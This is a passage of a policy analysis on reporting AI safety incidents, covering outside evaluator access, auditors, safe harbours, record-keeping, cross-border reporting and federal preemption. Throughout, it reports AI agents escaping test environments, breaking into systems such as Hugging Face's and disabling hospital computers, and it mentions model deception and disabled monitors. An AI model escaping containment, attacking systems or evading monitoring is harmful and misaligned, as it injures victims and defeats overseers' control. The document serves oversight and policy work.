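On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR staff as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. METR can publish its findings about incidents without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio,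 need permission to publish.

METR's staff can look for incidents the company has overlooked as well as ones it has hidden, but they have no right to see customer data, details of model architecture or material under attorney-client privilege. The privilege exception could conceal a great deal. If a developer had its lawyers direct an investigation, as companies often do after data breaches, evaluators on these terms could not insist on seeing the results.

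The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give four organisations more limited access. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also request delays in publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

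Limits on talking to employees make it harder for Apollo to discover hidden incidents. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must inform the company before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer without that approval could therefore not tell the assessors about a concealed break-in without first being identified to her employer. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

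The other three agreements are also limited. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These terms are better suited to studying model behaviour than to finding events that managers want to hide.

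Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the regulator. Neither company has announced any duty for its evaluators to tell a government what they find. METR could presumably tell an official anything it was free to publish. Apollo's position is less clear because the published terms address publication but not a private call to the attorney general. Any member of the public can send California a report of a critical safety incident, but an evaluator who did so would have no protection under SB 53 if the developer then ended the contract. A law could fix this by voiding any contract term that stops an evaluator from reporting an incident to the government.

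### Compliance auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. Under the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, the auditor would check whether the developer had followed its published safety framework, including the part on critical safety incidents. The developer would have to open its unredacted records, systems and staff to the auditor, but could restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the premises. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result.

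An audit like this is better at finding missing procedures than rare events. Anthropic found three break-ins when it searched more than 141,000 test runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding even one, and would have had to read about 29,000 for a 50% chance. Auditors should therefore start with alerts, unusual network traffic and gaps in the logs. They can use AI to search the rest, but they should check its output. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site and used AI agents for much of their analysis. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

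The auditor would give its report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a redacted version and send it to the Commerce Department and the US attorney general. Another provision would require the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy. The auditor would have no duty to contact the government, even if it discovered an incident that the developer was still hiding.

The bill is stricter with the biggest companies, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce to assess their safety continuously. The verifier sends its findings to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

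| Who finds the hidden incident | May they tell a government? | Must they? |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee under SB 53 | Yes, with protection from retaliation | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, at least what it may publish | No announced duty |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear before publication | No announced duty |
| Annual auditor under the FRONTIER Act | No express right | No |
| Licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Yes, in its reports to Commerce | Within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk; within 7 days if new information overturns an earlier finding that safety was adequate |

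The verifier may also refer violations to the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general, but only those of the section on verification. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the bill, read literally, gives a verifier no express right to refer a developer for hiding an incident, which is one of the violations it is most likely to notice. Congress could correct this by letting verifiers and auditors refer any violation of the Act.

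### Affected third parties

Victims have the strongest reason to disclose an incident, and they don't depend on the developer's records to do so. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If OpenAI first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, as OpenAI maintains, the victim had detected an attack that OpenAI's own monitoring had not.

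Hugging Face is also a technology company with skilled investigators, whereas a small clinic might notice only that its computers had failed. A victim may see the damage without knowing that an AI agent caused it, or see nothing, like the police whose spam filter caught the false tip. Victims also never learn of near misses or dangerous capabilities inside a laboratory.

GovAI recommends that laws require more reliable attribution of agents' actions. Developers could attach a cryptographic signature to whatever their agents send over the internet, so that a clinic could check who sent a suspicious command. This would work for agents that stay within their normal systems, but an agent that has escaped or is using stolen passwords may send messages without the signature. Developers would therefore also need to record all traffic leaving their test environments. The clinic could then give an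 official the time and source of the attack, and the official could ask each developer to search its records for a match.

### Independent researchers

Researchers outside a company can test its released models and compare its promises with its publications. The Midas Project based its September accusation against OpenAI on missing risk assessments, Forlini reported. But outsiders cannot see unreleased models or internal logs, and companies may ignore their findings. Independent researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, which at first dismissed their reports, according to Frenkel and colleagues. OpenAI says it now acts promptly on such reports.

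Researchers also take legal risks. Testing whether a model will help an attacker usually means asking it to, which may break the developer's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that researchers avoid such work because they fear lawsuits and the loss of their accounts. It proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure. It also proposed that developers promise not to suspend those people's accounts, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualifies so that criminals could not gain protection by calling themselves researchers.

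*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws that researchers find, a programme at each developer to receive reports, with legal protection for the people who send them, and a central body to pass reports to every company that might have the same flaw. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling only one developer may leave the rest exposed.

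Legal protection has advanced little since then. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt generative AI research from the copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would create a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of flaws, which resembles the central body. The summary by House Science Committee Republicans does not mention any protection for researchers. Developers have given access to evaluators they chose, but this does not protect a graduate student who finds a dangerous flaw without an invitation.

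This kind of safe harbour protects the person who found the flaw without changing the developer's liability, so victims lose nothing. It should not cover testers who steal data or damage other people's systems. If a researcher's report contains enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, it would also start the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period, even if the developer dismissed the report.

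### Government inspection

The U.S. House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Commerce Department investigate without waiting for a tip. The Department could inspect and obtain a developer's records, take testimony under oath, issue subpoenas and investigate abroad where the law allows. For example, an inspector could ask for every alert that a company's monitor rated serious in March and check which ones led to reports. The subpoena power covers "any person", but the same sentence refers to material from a developer "or other person subject to this section". A cloud provider or testing firm could therefore argue that the Act does not apply to it, so Congress should name both kinds of company in the text.

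The bill sets no schedule for inspections. If Commerce inspected developers only after a scandal, it would do little to expose unreported events. A few inspections a year at random times would do more, because each developer would have to prepare for one.

SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect. The attorney general has other powers, but he opened his investigation of OpenAI only in September, after the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. His figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and the Associated Press reports that his complaint says the true extent of the violations remains unknown. An investigator can subpoena a company's records, but one who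 cannot search them independently still depends on the company's own count.

### Records

All of these investigators except victims need records, and a developer that expects an investigation has a reason to keep fewer of them. GovAI therefore recommends that laws specify which data frontier developers must preserve. Current rules mostly cover finished documents. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their publications for five years, and the EU's Code requires signatories to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. Neither rule would necessarily preserve the raw logs of an incident that nobody has noticed yet.

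A useful record-keeping rule would cover each agent's instructions, the commands it ran, its outgoing traffic, the model version, and every monitoring alert and who reviewed it. The developer should store these records where its agents cannot alter them. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip and about three months to find its earliest break-in, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of both. Keeping everything for a year would be safer, but it would be expensive and would intrude on customers' privacy. A legislature could limit the full year to tests and internal use, and require a shorter period for customers' data unless an alert had flagged it. If required logs were missing, a court could presume that they would have hurt the developer's case.

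### When somebody else reports first

A safe harbour that is always available could make silence more attractive. In the hospital example, a report costs the developer $45 million with protection and $105 million without it. If the law protects any report, however late, and does not punish delay, the developer can stay silent and file only if an employee or the hospital exposes the break-in. With a 30% chance of exposure, this costs it $13.5 million on average, compared with $45 million for reporting at once.

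The protections in the AI Incident Reporting Act do not depend on when a report is made. Its daily fines would discourage delay, and its evidence rule offers less protection once somebody else has reported the event, because the hospital can use whatever it learned independently. Still, the law would be stronger if its protections could expire. The table assumes a 10% chance each week that somebody else reports first, and leaves out fines.

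| Rule | What another week of waiting costs the developer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for any report within 15 days | Nothing until the deadline, then $60 million in lost protection | It reports on day 15 |
| Protection only for the first to report | $6 million on average | It reports quickly, but has a strong reason to keep others quiet |
| Protection for 72 hours in any case, then only if nobody else has reported | Nothing for three days, then $6 million a week on average | It checks the basic facts and reports |

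Protecting only the first to report works in antitrust because companies are racing each other, but an AI developer would be racing its own employees. An employee who went to the attorney general first would cost her employer $60 million, which is 6,000 times California's maximum fine for retaliating against her. Some companies would respond by telling fewer people about incidents. The 72-hour rule avoids most of this, because a company that reports in time keeps its protection even if an employee reports first.

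The 72-hour reporting period should start when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, including facts an employee gives her manager. She could then report internally and go to the government if the company did nothing within three days, though the law should not force her to wait, since her manager may be the person at fault.

A company that first hears of an incident from the victim should probably keep only part of its safe-harbour protection. Its report is still valuable, because the victim cannot see how the agent escaped or what else it attacked, so the law should keep a prompt report out of evidence. But the regulator has less reason to reduce the fine, since the company's monitoring didn't detect the incident before the victim did.

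The AI Incident Reporting Act also needs a time limit because it protects material that a company created solely to prepare a report it submitted. Suppose a developer drafts a report in April but decides not to file it, and an employee gives the draft to the attorney general in August. The draft is apparently usable as evidence because the company has not submitted a report. If the company then files one, it can argue that the draft is now protected. Limiting the protection to reports filed on time would prevent a company from using a late report to suppress evidence that it had chosen not to report.

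## When several governments and courts learn the same facts

A developer that reports on time to one government will often have to report to others too. A promise of protection binds only the government that made it and any government under its authority. Congress can therefore bind the states, but California cannot bind Congress or New York, and no American legislature can control what the European Commission does with a report it receives.

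### One incident, four reports

Suppose the AI Incident Reporting Act has become law and New York's RAISE Act is in force. An AI agent run by a large Californian developer disables the computers at a hospital in San Diego and another in Lyon, and two patients suffer serious injuries before engineers stop the agent. Customers in New York use the same model. The developer learns all this on 5 April.

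| Recipient and deadline | Who else may get the report | Whom its protections bind | What others can still demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, 7 April | National authorities, and foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential | EU institutions and member states | The developer's own copy, through an American court |
| New York's financial regulator, 8 April | Other officials, apparently on terms like California's | State officials who answer records requests | The developer's copy, by subpoena |
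| US Commerce Department, 12 April | Other federal agencies and ten congressional leaders | All American governments and courts | The copies sent to the other three |
| California's Office of Emergency Services, 20 April | The legislature, the governor, federal and state agencies | State officials who answer records requests | The developer's copy, by subpoena |

The report to the EU is due first. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential material, but the Commission may still use the report to enforce the Act. An American plaintiff can also ask a US court to make the developer hand over its own copy. The Commission has faced this problem in cartel cases, and since 2006 it has let companies confess to price-fixing orally so that American plaintiffs have no written statement to demand. An oral first notice might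 suit an AI developer too, though engineers elsewhere would soon need a written account.

Commerce's copy has the best protection. The bill's evidence rule would apply in both state and federal courts, and in 2003 the Supreme Court upheld a similar rule that kept certain road-safety data out of state lawsuits. But the text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers only a report "submitted under this section" and material created solely to prepare it, and the developer submitted its other three reports under other laws. A patient's lawyer could demand the California report even if it matched the federal one word for word. A draft used for all four reports would also lose its protection, because it wasn't created solely for the federal one.

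The bill's limit on government use could have the opposite effect. It bars states from bringing enforcement actions with "information submitted under this section". California's attorney general would argue that he was using his own copy of the information. The developer would reply that it was the same information, and that filing it with Commerce had barred him from using it. If a court agreed, the federal report would make part of California's law unenforceable. Congress could avoid both results by extending the evidence rule to reports of the same incident under other laws, and by letting states act on information they obtained under their own laws.

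The ten congressional leaders could also disclose the report. The bill's protections apply to copies shared with an "agency", a term that does not include Congress. The Constitution also shields members from lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court held that nobody could question him about it in court. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs promised investigations of AI companies after November's elections, so a developer could reasonably worry that a member would disclose its report.

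Other bills would create more copies of incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports that developers send to Commerce. The bill would require Commerce to restrict access to staff who need the information, but its exemption from public-records requests covers only the work of licensed verifiers, and it has no rule for requests made to the states. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes another bill, introduced by Lieu with Moran, that would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Those reports would not get the protections of Moran's other bill unless Congress added them.

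Foreign courts wouldn't be bound by an American evidence rule, so a French judge could ignore it if the patient in Lyon sued in France. Her lawyers could also ask a US federal court to order the developer to produce documents for use abroad. The Supreme Court allowed such requests for European Commission proceedings in 2004, in a dispute between the chipmakers Intel and AMD. The statute that permits these requests protects privileged material, so a judge might refuse to order the release of the report the developer filed with Commerce, but H.R. 9477 doesn't mention foreign proceedings.

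### What investors can learn

Securities law can force a company to publish facts that a reporting law keeps confidential. Publicly traded American companies must file regular reports, and those reports must not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies don't have to announce every piece of bad news.

A company that doesn't disclose an incident can later be sued by its investors, as Google's parent, Alphabet, was. In 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then said in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued after a newspaper revealed the bug. An appeals court let much of the case proceed in 2021, because warning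 that a problem might occur can mislead investors if it has already occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose a listed company reports an escaped agent to Commerce in confidence on 12 April, then warns in its quarterly report on 30 April that its agents "could" escape. H.R. 9477 would keep the confidential report out of an investors' lawsuit, but not the emails and logs. If the company instead describes the escape in its quarterly report, the hospital's lawyers can read that and use it in court. The duty to investors applies whether or not the company told Commerce, so reporting to Commerce adds little to this risk.

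A separate rule gives listed companies four business days to announce a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material. The rule mainly covers harm to a company's own systems. If a listed company owned the San Diego hospital, the rule would fit that company better than the developer, and the public might learn of the attack from the victim's filing. The US attorney general can delay such announcements for national security or public safety. A similar delay would make sense for AI incidents while the danger continues, but a permanent exemption would let a company sell shares to people who did not know what it had told the government.

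### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission had opened no formal proceedings against Anthropic or OpenAI by early December 2026, although Bloomberg had reported that it was planning to. According to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, officials said at the end of July that the two companies, which had told the Commission about the break-ins early, would report more. In October the AI Office asked them about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had called this an investigation.

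The AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, so the Commission did not need formal proceedings to ask for it. A penalty would be harder to justify, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply during tests, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation stretches the usual meaning of putting a product on the market, because OpenAI wasn't offering the escaped agents to anyone.

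Article 55 is probably a firmer basis. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from developing them. The Commission could argue that poorly contained tests breached this duty, and OpenAI could answer that the duty does not cover a model it had not released. Another difficulty is that the Commission's power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins that the companies disclosed in July. EU law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so a fine would be easier to defend if it concerned failures that continued into August.

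The inquiry is poor evidence that the Commission punishes companies for being candid, since the Hugging Face attack became public anyway. It does show how facts known to one government can reach another. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Eight days earlier, California had sued OpenAI, alleging more than 80 losses of control in a public complaint that the Commission can read. California's lawyers can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce what it told the Commission. If the two accounts differ, either government could use the difference against the company.

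### The right to silence

The Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination does not protect companies, reasoning that a state creates a corporation and keeps the right to inspect its affairs. A frontier developer therefore can't refuse to file an incident report on the ground that the report might incriminate it.

An AI developer's employees have the privilege against self-incrimination, but they can't use it to protect the company. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a company's president had to hand over its records even if they might incriminate him, but that prosecutors could not tell the jury he had produced them. If the manager who switched off a monitor refuses to describe what he did, the developer must find somebody else to write the report. The Court said much the same in a 1970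 case about written questions from food and drug regulators.

Individuals keep some protection when one government compels their testimony and another wants to use it. Since 1964, federal prosecutors have not been able to use testimony that a state compels under immunity, or evidence derived from it. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), an appeals court applied a similar rule to testimony that British regulators had compelled from two bankers. The court threw out their convictions because another trader had read the testimony before becoming an important witness for the American prosecutors. But in 1998 the Supreme Court held that fear of a foreign prosecution does not by itself entitle a witness to stay silent. An engineer questioned in California could therefore have to answer even if a French prosecutor might later use what she said.

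EU law gives companies more protection. Under *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), a competition case, a company must supply documents and facts but need not answer questions that would make it admit an offence. The same principle would probably apply to questions from the AI Office. If so, the developer could refuse to make an admission to the AI Office that a US law required it to make to the Commerce Department, but the privilege would protect it little if Commerce then shared that admission with the AI Office.

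### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer might argue that a reporting law forces it to describe its own product as dangerous.

The leading case for the government is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose facts in their advertising. Under the Court's test, a state may compel a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this test to a California law that made certain pregnancy clinics advertise state services, including abortion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked part of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they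 defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the law made companies take positions on disputed subjects.

An incident report is mostly dates and events, so a requirement to file one should survive a legal challenge. The parts most open to challenge are those that call for an opinion, such as whether a model's deception shows a higher risk of catastrophe. The government's case is also stronger when reports are confidential. In 2011 an appeals court rejected an investment adviser's objection to reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the adviser's complaint about publication was premature. By that reasoning, a law that makes developers publish their risk assessments is easier to challenge than one that makes them report to an official in private.

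No developer appears to have brought such a challenge against SB 53's reporting duty. The closest case is xAI's lawsuit against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend that law. xAI and the Justice Department also sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required developers to tell the attorney general about risks of discrimination. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the Act before any court ruled.

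### Letting a federal report count in the states

SB 53 contains a way to reduce the number of reports. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," SB 53's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and violating that standard counts as violating SB 53. The federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send California a copy. If only Commerce received the report, California's attorney general would have no separate report to use, and the federal protections would cover the only report filed in the United States.

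This is a good design, but no mandatory federal rule yet exists for California to designate. The office also doesn't have to designate one, and other states may choose differently. Davis Polk notes that New York's new AI office can approve federal standards too. California might accept the seven-day deadline in H.R. 9477 because it is shorter than the state's own 15 days, while New York might reject it because it is longer than 72 hours. California would also have to decide whether it was willing to stop receiving reports itself. If it did and Commerce failed to act on them, the state might learn of an escaped agent only when somebody got hurt.

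### One federal rule

Preemption, by which a federal law displaces state laws, would not require the states' agreement. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described this as matching preemption to the functions the bill takes over. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that her office also said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The word "new" is open to dispute, since a state could argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligations.

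Developers have a fair case for a single rule. In the Lyon and San Diego example, the engineers who understand the attack must help write four reports in 15 days, under different definitions, while repairing the damage. A small difference in wording between two reports can look like concealment. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard". The industry group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast points out, this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and nearly all of it is tax revenue from faster use of AI rather than savings on incident reporting.

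The states' best argument is that they acted when Congress did not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the states have tried several approaches, and that the moderate ones became law while the most demanding failed. It recommends using the results in a federal law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also treats California's law as a source of evidence for federal policy, and adds that many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. State lawmakers also distrust federal promises. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, warning that companies would use the freeze in court to get state measures struck down, Broadband Breakfast reported.

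Timing strengthens the states' case. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws immediately, while its system of private verifiers would take years to build. Incident reporting has a similar but shorter gap. Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for reports, and until it did, a developer might have nowhere to send a federal report and no enforceable duty to send a state one. Congress could close this gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal channel opens. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the bill's June predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance.

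Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws stand. That meets the states' objection but brings back the developers' problem, because a developer would still file separately in every stricter state. The outline would also be hard to apply, because someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective" overall. A law with a 48-hour deadline that covers only injuries, for example, is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in one respect and weaker in another.

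Neither version would stop the lawsuits. The July bill would not preempt generally applicable state laws, and California sued OpenAI under laws of that kind. The president also cannot preempt state laws on his own. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal law. But only a court can strike down a state law, and it must base that decision on a federal statute or the Constitution. No federal law would excuse a developer from reporting to the European Union.

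### Agreements between agencies

For the EU, that leaves agreements between the agencies, for which competition authorities offer a model. They usually ask a company that has confessed to a cartel for permission before they exchange what it told them, and the company often agrees because it wants the authorities to coordinate. An agreement between Commerce and the AI Office could let either pass on the technical facts at once, so that hospitals in both places could protect themselves. The receiving agency would promise not to base a fine on the report unless it had found the same facts independently. Article 78 already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under such arrangements.

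The agreement would bind only the agencies that signed it. California's Office of Emergency Services could not commit the state's separately elected attorney general, and Commerce could not commit the Federal Trade Commission. Courts could still order the developer to produce its copy of a report, and either side could withdraw. A developer could not easily sue to enforce a promise between two governments. Still, the agreement would need no new statute if it stayed within the agencies' existing powers, and it could at least set one form and one definition of the time of discovery. Congress could then make Commerce's promise binding in American courts.
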